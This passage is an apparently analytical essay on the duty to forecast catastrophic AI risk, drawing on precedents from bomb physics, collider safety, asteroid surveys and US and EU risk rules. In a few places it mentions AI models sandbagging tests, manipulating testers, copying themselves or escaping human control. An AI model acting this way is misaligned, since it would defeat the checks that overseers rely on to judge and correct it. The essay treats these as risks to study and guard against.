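Philosophers disagree about how far such blame extends. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance itself. If the doctor did not realise that he needed to read the journal, we would have to ask whether he was to blame for not realising it, and so on back, until we found a moment when he knew he should do something and failed to do it. We can rarely be sure that there was such a moment, so people may be to blame for their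 ignorance much less often than we suppose.

The heads of AI companies could not easily use this excuse. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Amodei had also put the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%. If they fail to investigate, they do so knowing there is something to look for, whereas a nurse who has seen a few headlines may not know this.

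A defender of the companies might say that Smith's doctor could have found the answer in print, while no journal contains the date of advanced AI or the chance that it kills us. Nobody is to blame for missing what they could not have discovered. But an inquiry can be worth making even if it often fails. Clifford's shipowner should have hired a surveyor even if the surveyor missed half of all rotten hulls. The duty is to make a reasonable effort. How much effort is reasonable depends on the grounds for suspicion, the possible harm, and the time and money an inquiry would take, which is also why we need not investigate the aliens.

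### The taxi driver

Häggström's main example involves a deliberate risk. You are in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead starts to open, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing all four of you. You refuse. If each life is valued at $10 million, the refusal is easy to justify, because the expected loss is 0.01 × 4 × $10 million, or $400,000.

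Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's model GPT-5, and finds three differences. The driver knows the probability, risks a few lives rather than eight billion, and asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to be even more careful than the driver.

He is least convincing about the stakes, because the possible benefits of AI are also far larger than a saving of five minutes. Many patients would accept a 1% risk of death for an operation that cured a serious illness, and Charles Jones's calculations suggested that people might accept a considerable risk of extinction for faster growth and longer lives. If the taxi were carrying a patient to hospital, jumping might be the right decision, though the driver would still have to ask first.

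The lack of consent is therefore the better reason to restrain AI developers. In his work on climate change, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Caney makes the related objection that the people who take the risk would get almost all the benefit, while others would bear much of the harm. The division is less extreme with AI, which is already useful to many people, but a catastrophe would also kill people who never use it.

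Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. Häggström acknowledges that if each person had a veto, nobody could build anything that affected many people, and much of the technological progress that made us wealthy would have been impossible. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such elections would still leave out people in other countries and people not yet born.

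Voters would also have to decide how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI development, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending the world, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. The risks may not be independent, because a flaw that is harmless in one model might also be harmless in the next. But a limit on the total risk is still safer than a separate limit for each model.

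The taxi case gives a strong reason to estimate risk. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of killing him, so whether the driver may proceed depends on the probability. A driver who has no idea whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10³⁰ should stop and find out. He owes his passengers that inquiry even if it is not the best use of his time.

Häggström thinks developers bear the burden of showing that the risk is small before they release a system. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's essay. No catastrophe followed, but that does not show that the release was safe.

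He doubts that current tests could provide such proof. No finite set of tests covers every situation, a clever model might pretend to be weaker than it is, and a dangerous model might manipulate the people testing it. If he is right, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban on more powerful systems, which is roughly what he wants. People who oppose a ban can accept the smaller duty of estimating the risk as well as present methods allow and saying how uncertain the estimate is.

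### Precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that we should act before the evidence is complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two standard versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. At the 1998 Wingspread Conference, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists said that precautions *should* be taken, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

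The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, like Neil Manson, has objected that very strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid the remedy as well as the danger. But *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sunstein also relies on the distinction between risk, where we know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where we don't.

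Others narrow the rule by limiting the dangers it covers. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) would reserve it for a small and precisely defined class of risks. LSE's *Risky Business* explains that the rule doesn't forbid crossing a road, because the worst outcome is being hit by a car, which is terrible but not a catastrophe. Häggström's essay replies that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster, since a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The rule therefore has to exclude possibilities that are too far-fetched, as well as harms that are too small.

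Some philosophers make the rule exact with *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can count against forecasting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast is a loss of 1, a defence a loss of 10 and a catastrophe a loss of 500. The table shows the result in three situations.

| | A forecast would lead to a successful defence | There is no threat | Nothing can prevent the catastrophe |
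|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | −11 | −1 | −501 |
| Do not forecast | −500 | 0 | −500 |

The worst result of forecasting is −501, and the worst result of not forecasting is −500, so maximin favours saving the money. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly thinks the cautious choice is to leave a dying lake alone, even if adding a chemical might save it. The lake might die anyway, and animals would then have drunk contaminated water for nothing.

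Another rule, *minimax regret*, gives the opposite answer. Regret is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got in the same situation. The maximum regret is 1 for someone who forecasts and 489 for someone who doesn't, so this rule strongly favours forecasting.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only under certain conditions. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the threats must be realistic, and the options maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. Maximin must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and people must care little about gaining more than that. Forecasting can't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because the catastrophe might happen anyway. A permanent halt to AI might come closer, but people who hope AI will cure them care a great deal about what they would lose.

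The best version of the precautionary principle for this argument is David Resnik's more modest one, which says we should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. Reasonable measures are, among other things, effective, affordable and proportionate to the threat. A small forecasting team is easily affordable and proportionate. The fourth premise already covers whether it would be effective, and precaution can make forecasting a duty only if that premise holds.

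### Who owes what

These grounds support different kinds of duty. Philosophers since Kant have distinguished *perfect* duties, which require a particular act, from *imperfect* ones, which require us to pursue a goal but leave us considerable freedom over how and when. Keeping a promise is a perfect duty, while helping people in need is an imperfect one, since nobody can help everyone and each person may choose whom to help.

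AI developers have the most demanding duty, because they create the risk, profit from it and know most about their own systems. They owe the people they endanger a serious estimate of how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe, and this is close to a perfect duty. Häggström thinks the companies continue partly because they believe someone else will build the technology if they don't, but he insists that explaining their behaviour does not excuse it. The belief is an especially weak excuse for not estimating the risk, because a company can study its own system and still compete.

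But people with billions of dollars at stake are poor judges of whether their product is safe. So part of their duty is to give outsiders the access and evidence to check. METR's study of AI research inside Anthropic shows that this is possible, but its redactions show that the public may be unable to judge the result even when outsiders have access.

Governments have a different reason to act. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy because he thought private individuals acted on too small a scale for it to apply to them. The Rio Declaration likewise applies to states, each according to its capabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a state duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. Governments can also make companies disclose what they know, which universities cannot do. A government must fund some competent forecasting, but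 may choose between an agency, a tournament and grants.

Jonas worried that elected governments would neglect the future because people not yet born have no vote or lobby. He considered whether only a benevolent tyranny could impose the necessary restraint, and critics have called him an authoritarian for it. Dinneen reads those passages as warnings meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily before they are forced to. Whatever Jonas intended, a government could pay a hundred forecasters without emergency powers.

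Researchers who did not build the technology usually have only an imperfect duty, so a machine-learning expert who spends her career on malaria does nothing wrong. She has more reason to work on AI risk if few others could do it, just as the only doctor on a plane has more reason to help a sick passenger than one of twenty doctors would. If she publishes a forecast, she takes on a perfect duty to report it honestly, including how unsure she is.

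Ordinary people owe much less. They can pay their share of the cost of forecasting through taxes, and as voters they might learn enough to judge what politicians propose. Häggström wants to mobilise the many people who tell pollsters they would like AI development to slow down. His campaign is for prevention, and someone can support forecasting without joining it.

### How a few people can do it for everyone

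If we ought to forecast advanced AI, we share a duty to make sure that somebody does it, but we don't each have to make forecasts. Similarly, the residents of a town beside a dangerous river should make sure that someone watches the water level, but the town would gain nothing if every resident watched it. This shared duty can hardly be too demanding, because Chalmers's hundred researchers would cost each person in the world a quarter of a cent a year, or each American about six cents if the United States paid alone.

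The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that a random group of strangers, such as passengers who watch an assault on a train, can be to blame for failing to organise themselves when it is obvious that they should. This is a useful answer to the objection that humanity can't have duties because it can't make decisions. On Held's view, people who lack an institution to forecast a serious danger have a duty to help create one. For AI the institutions mostly exist, so the practical problem is to decide which of them is responsible. Nobody may do the forecasting if governments assume that universities are doing it and universities assume that companies are.

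The duty to provide forecasters weakens as more of them start work. In the earlier example of a 1% threat, one forecaster was worth 3.42 and perfect knowledge was worth 4.9. Three equally good forecasters whose errors are independent would together be worth about 4.49. All later forecasters combined could add at most 0.41, and one who copied the others would add nothing. A new team can therefore add more by studying a neglected question than by recalculating the date of AGI. Many groups already publish dates, but the largest disagreement is about what advanced AI would do once it arrived, so a new researcher has more reason to work on that question.

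A developer's duty does not weaken in the same way. Even if other people are studying bridges, a taxi driver still has to know about his own car and this gap, though he could rely on an inspector who had examined both. Similarly, a company could meet much of its duty through independent evaluators, but only if they had seen enough to judge its system, and it would need a new assessment when the system changed.

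Nobody can finish forecasting permanently while the technology keeps changing, just as a town can't stop watching its river after one dry year. But people may pause when another study wouldn't be worth doing, and resume when new evidence appears. If the forecasts already justify building a defence, commissioning another forecast instead would be a way of avoiding the duty.

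## Where is estimating catastrophic risk already required?

A duty to estimate a small chance of disaster would have precedents. Physicists accepted a similar duty before testing an atomic bomb and before switching on particle colliders. American law requires a survey of dangerous asteroids and a regular estimate of existential risk. Some AI companies have also agreed to forecast when their models will become more dangerous.

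### Would the air catch fire?

By 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the American atomic bomb project, was worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy released might heat the next layer of air enough for the reaction to spread. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that several physicists calculated that this could not happen.

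Three of the project's scientists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, wrote up the argument in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. They found that the loss was larger at every temperature, even though they chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. But they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work.

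The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, checked the conclusion against stars, which contain the same elements as air and water. Their centres are about twenty times as hot as the air around an exploding bomb, yet they burn for millions or billions of years without exploding. Bethe (1946) judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but insisted that physicists redo the calculation before testing any improved design.

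Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew a harsher lesson from the episode. CSET quotes him as saying that physicists did the calculations only after the first test, and that we should assess new technologies beforehand. His advice is good, but Bethe remembered physicists settling the question by 1942. The best-known report is dated a year after the test, which may explain the confusion.

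The most famous estimate of the risk that an atomic bomb would destroy the earth probably did not come from a calculation. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. According to Buck, Compton said he would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. When another scientist repeated the figure in 1975, the physicist Hans Bethe answered that igniting the atmosphere was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 2000 the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports that Bethe thought Compton had made it up. Kent still believes that Compton gave Buck the figure, because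 Compton never corrected her.

Compton's limit of three in a million is interesting even if his estimate is worthless. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a chance that size of killing everyone meant an expected 6,900 deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. But in the same interview he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which sounds like Hans Jonas's absolute ban on gambling with humanity. The two remarks are consistent only if Compton treated any chance below his limit as zero, as probability discounters do.

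### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, wants AI companies to follow Compton's example. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he and three students defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He thinks governments would find the political will for international safety rules if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it. The article gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck printed.

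The comparison with 1945 makes Tegmark's figure sound firmer than it is. The bomb physicists knew how fast hot air loses energy and could put an upper limit on how fast it gains energy. Nobody has equally well-tested equations for whether people can control a machine far more intelligent than they are. The summit attendees gave the highest estimates in the surveys, with a median of 25% for catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Tegmark's figure assumes that the highly advanced AI exists, which explains some of the gap between the two figures but probably not all of it.

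*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching it had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to rely on experts' imprecise and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason for AI companies to publish their estimates, but they should say how much of each number is calculation and how much is opinion.

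### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 people began to ask whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, might destroy the planet. Physicists looked most closely at the danger of a "strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that might convert every atomic nucleus it touched into more of the same matter, until it had converted the whole Earth. They had strong theoretical reasons to think this would not happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

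Kent thought the evidence from nature was much less reassuring than the two groups had claimed. One group's main result was a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The other group had at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

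The physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk, so the true risk could still be zero. Kent complained that nobody had decided how low a limit needed to be. He suggested a standard based on British rules for nuclear waste, which allow a yearly chance of about one in a million for an accident that might kill five people. To keep the expected loss the same for a danger to six billion people, the yearly chance would have to be below about one in a quadrillion. He wanted people to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed an experiment, and to give the assessment to experts with no stake in the result.

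Some physicists preferred a looser test, under which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent replied that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not justify the deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

AI would fail either test by a wide margin. The low estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2056 is 1 in 1,250, which amounts to 6.4 million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone. A limit of one in a quadrillion may be too strict for AI, since AI may also bring far larger benefits than a collider. But if 120 expected deaths justified years of argument about a physics experiment, 6.4 million would seem to justify a careful estimate of the risk from AI.

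CERN faced the same questions when it built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculated that cosmic-ray collisions had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes on Earth and a billion on the Sun. But particles created by cosmic rays move fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas a microscopic black hole created in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop fast-moving black holes. They concluded that black holes and strangelets from the LHC "present no conceivable danger". Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, the kind of arrangement Kent had objected to.

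### When the calculation may be wrong

One of those four, Michelangelo Mangano, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why we should not take such numbers at face value. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the argument may be flawed:

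chance of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × chance of catastrophe if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × chance of catastrophe if it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

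A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal examined its papers as closely as the top journals do. Nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

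The Brookhaven safety case also had a flaw, which Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, five years after the collider started running. Anyone who asks whether planets survive such collisions must be living on one that has, so the Earth's survival would look the same to us even if most planets had been destroyed. But after correcting for this effect, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the earlier limit.

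When Ord presented the idea, Mangano objected that he could apply a 1 in 1,000 chance of error to everything. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord answered that the method is only for experiments that could end humanity, not for those whose results people can correct later. The paper adds that far-fetched worries cancel out, since dropping a pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it.

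Mangano could still ask why the chance of catastrophe should be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. If an engineer's report on a bridge contains an arithmetic error, we should return to what we believed about the bridge before reading it, and most bridges are safe. Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is the hardest to estimate. They recommend adding independent arguments, so that a catastrophe would require all of them to fail. The LHC's defenders did this for black holes, arguing that any the collider produced would evaporate, and that even if they did not, the survival of dense stars showed that they were harmless.

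For AI, the formula mostly changes the estimates of people who are confident that there is no danger. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but the sceptic allows a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall estimate should then be about 1 in 10,000. Someone who starts from 3%, and allows a 1% chance of being wrong and a 10% risk in that case, moves only to 3.07%. A discounter with a threshold of one in a million needs a figure below one in a trillion to dismiss every forecast. That would require roughly a one-in-a-million chance of error and a one-in-a-million risk even if they were wrong, and few arguments about the future of technology are that reliable.

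### Counting asteroids

Ord and colleagues write that when a risk threatens a great many lives, it is "not only rational but morally imperative" to examine it. Their example is asteroids, which U.S. law requires the government to examine. According to a letter in the U.S. Senate's *NEO Surveyor* (2026), Congress told NASA in 1994 to plan a catalogue of at least 90% of near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across. In 2005 it ordered NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020.

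NASA had found 90% of the larger objects by 2010, according to I-Connect007's *NASA Approves Asteroid Hunting Space Telescope to Continue Development*, but it missed the second deadline. Twenty years after the 2005 law, astronomers had found only 44% of the smaller ones (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*). Amy Mainzer, the astronomer who leads the project to build a better telescope, told Congress that the search has fallen behind because existing telescopes are not sensitive enough to see enough of these faint objects while they are far away (Mainzer (2025), *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*).

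The new telescope, NEO Surveyor, will search from space for the asteroids' heat. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that a funding shortage raised the telescope's expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028. It may now launch in 2027 and will then need 10 to 12 years for the survey, so NASA will probably finish in the late 2030s, well after the 2020 deadline. The law was evidently not enough without funding for the telescope needed to comply with it.

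The danger from asteroids is small compared with the estimated danger from AI. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an asteroid about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, strikes about every 100,000 years. One about 3 kilometres across, which could devastate the world, strikes about every 10 million years. Over 30 years, those rates imply chances of about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 330,000. The low estimate for AI is more than 250 times the chance of the larger strike. The cost of the telescope would pay Chalmers's hundred researchers for 80 years.

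But asteroids are easier to forecast than AI. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid for long enough, they can calculate its path decades ahead, and publishing the result does not alter that path. An AI forecast leaves much more uncertainty and may affect what companies do.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 is big enough to devastate a city. In February 2025 NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within a week as new observations came in. To see why the estimate rose first, imagine that the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes the Earth. The chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If another observation shortens the line again and the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls almost to zero. The 3% was a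 reasonable estimate at the time, and astronomers were right to keep looking. The middle estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2056 is also 3%, but there is no equivalent of a telescope that could lower it within a week.

### A report every ten years

In 2022 Congress passed a broader law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Section 823 of title 6 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk within a year, then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for the likelihood of the events and the harm they would do. The Secretary must list even very unlikely threats and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade. The law defines existential risk as a risk of human extinction. It lists "emerging technologies" among the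 threats but does not mention AI.

This comes close to making the conclusion of the report's six-step argument a legal duty, at least for one government. Officials are not allowed to leave out a threat because it is improbable, and the 30-year period matches the upper end of the time range in the first premise.

RAND carried out the first assessment. The table gives some results from Willis and colleagues, with yearly rates converted into chances over 30 years.

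| Threat | How likely | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | About 1 in 330,000 over 30 years | Geological record and observations of asteroids |
| Supervolcano | About 1 in 500 over 30 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but poor knowledge of when and where the next will come |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
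| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues described how AI might cause a catastrophe. It could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, disrupt governments and infrastructure, or leave humans without power over their own future. They also listed possible precautions, such as keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, keeping the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and pausing development until safety rules exist. But they could not say with any confidence how much the risk would change over the next decade, and they listed no ways to recover from an AI catastrophe because they were too unsure what one would look like.

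The law permits this answer, since it requires separate estimates for each threat only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". Officials must also explain what prevents a better assessment and how to overcome it. Willis and colleagues recommend federal funding for research to reduce the uncertainty. They also recommend planning for a risk when adequate evidence supports the assessment. For AI, that advice could be dangerous if the evidence arrives too late to prepare, although they also say planners should adapt to uncertainty that nobody can remove.

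The ten-year reporting cycle also suits supervolcanoes much better than AI, whose measured abilities have been doubling every few months. If the law's schedule holds, the next report is due around the end of 2033, and several of the forecasts described earlier have AGI arriving by then.

### What AI companies have agreed to forecast

European rules put more of the work on developers. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, companies must divide the large-scale risks from their models into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain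 its assumptions and uncertainties.

Companies must also describe the safety and security measures they would need at each tier. If a company expects to reach the next tier in six months but the necessary security will take a year to build, it can see the problem before the model exists. A forecast of when AGI will arrive somewhere in the world would be much less useful for planning these measures.

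The main weakness is that a company defines its own tiers and makes its own forecast. It could set the next tier so high that the date looks distant. The code allows companies to use surveys and forecasts produced jointly with other companies, which could expose an estimate that was far from the others. Publishing only the combined forecast would keep a company from learning that it was behind, since that knowledge might make it more reckless.

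Someone must also read the forecasts and act on them. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to study the latest AI developments and work out what they meant for the office. They wanted a technical foresight unit and many more staff.

Officials and the companies that signed the code meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply it. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor is already releasing an unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses give companies a reason to overestimate how dangerous their rivals are, so an independent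 forecast of what the rivals are about to release would help.

### What does a six-week delay achieve?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

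So only about one-seventeenth of the delay becomes extra time for the world. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies have not stopped. Nobody can check the estimate directly, since we will never see what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. AI progress in the same group's AI 2027 scenario was faster than it has been in reality, which is a reason to treat the group's models with some caution.

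The estimate still helps people judge the decision. It should disappoint anyone who supported the delay mainly to give governments time to prepare. To judge the delay by the reason Amodei gave, people need to ask instead how much safer the next model will be after six more weeks of work.

Even a two-day delay might be worth something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI will arrive within ten years, that researchers are equally likely to finish a reliable defence on any day in that period, and that without the defence there is a 5% chance that everyone dies. Two more days would then give a 1 in 1,825 chance that the defence is ready when it would otherwise have been late. Multiplying that by 5% and by eight billion people gives about 220,000 expected lives saved. If governments could make every company stop for six weeks, including smaller-scale research, the gain would be 21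 times as large on the same assumptions, but governments would have to weigh it against a six-week delay in whatever good AI does.
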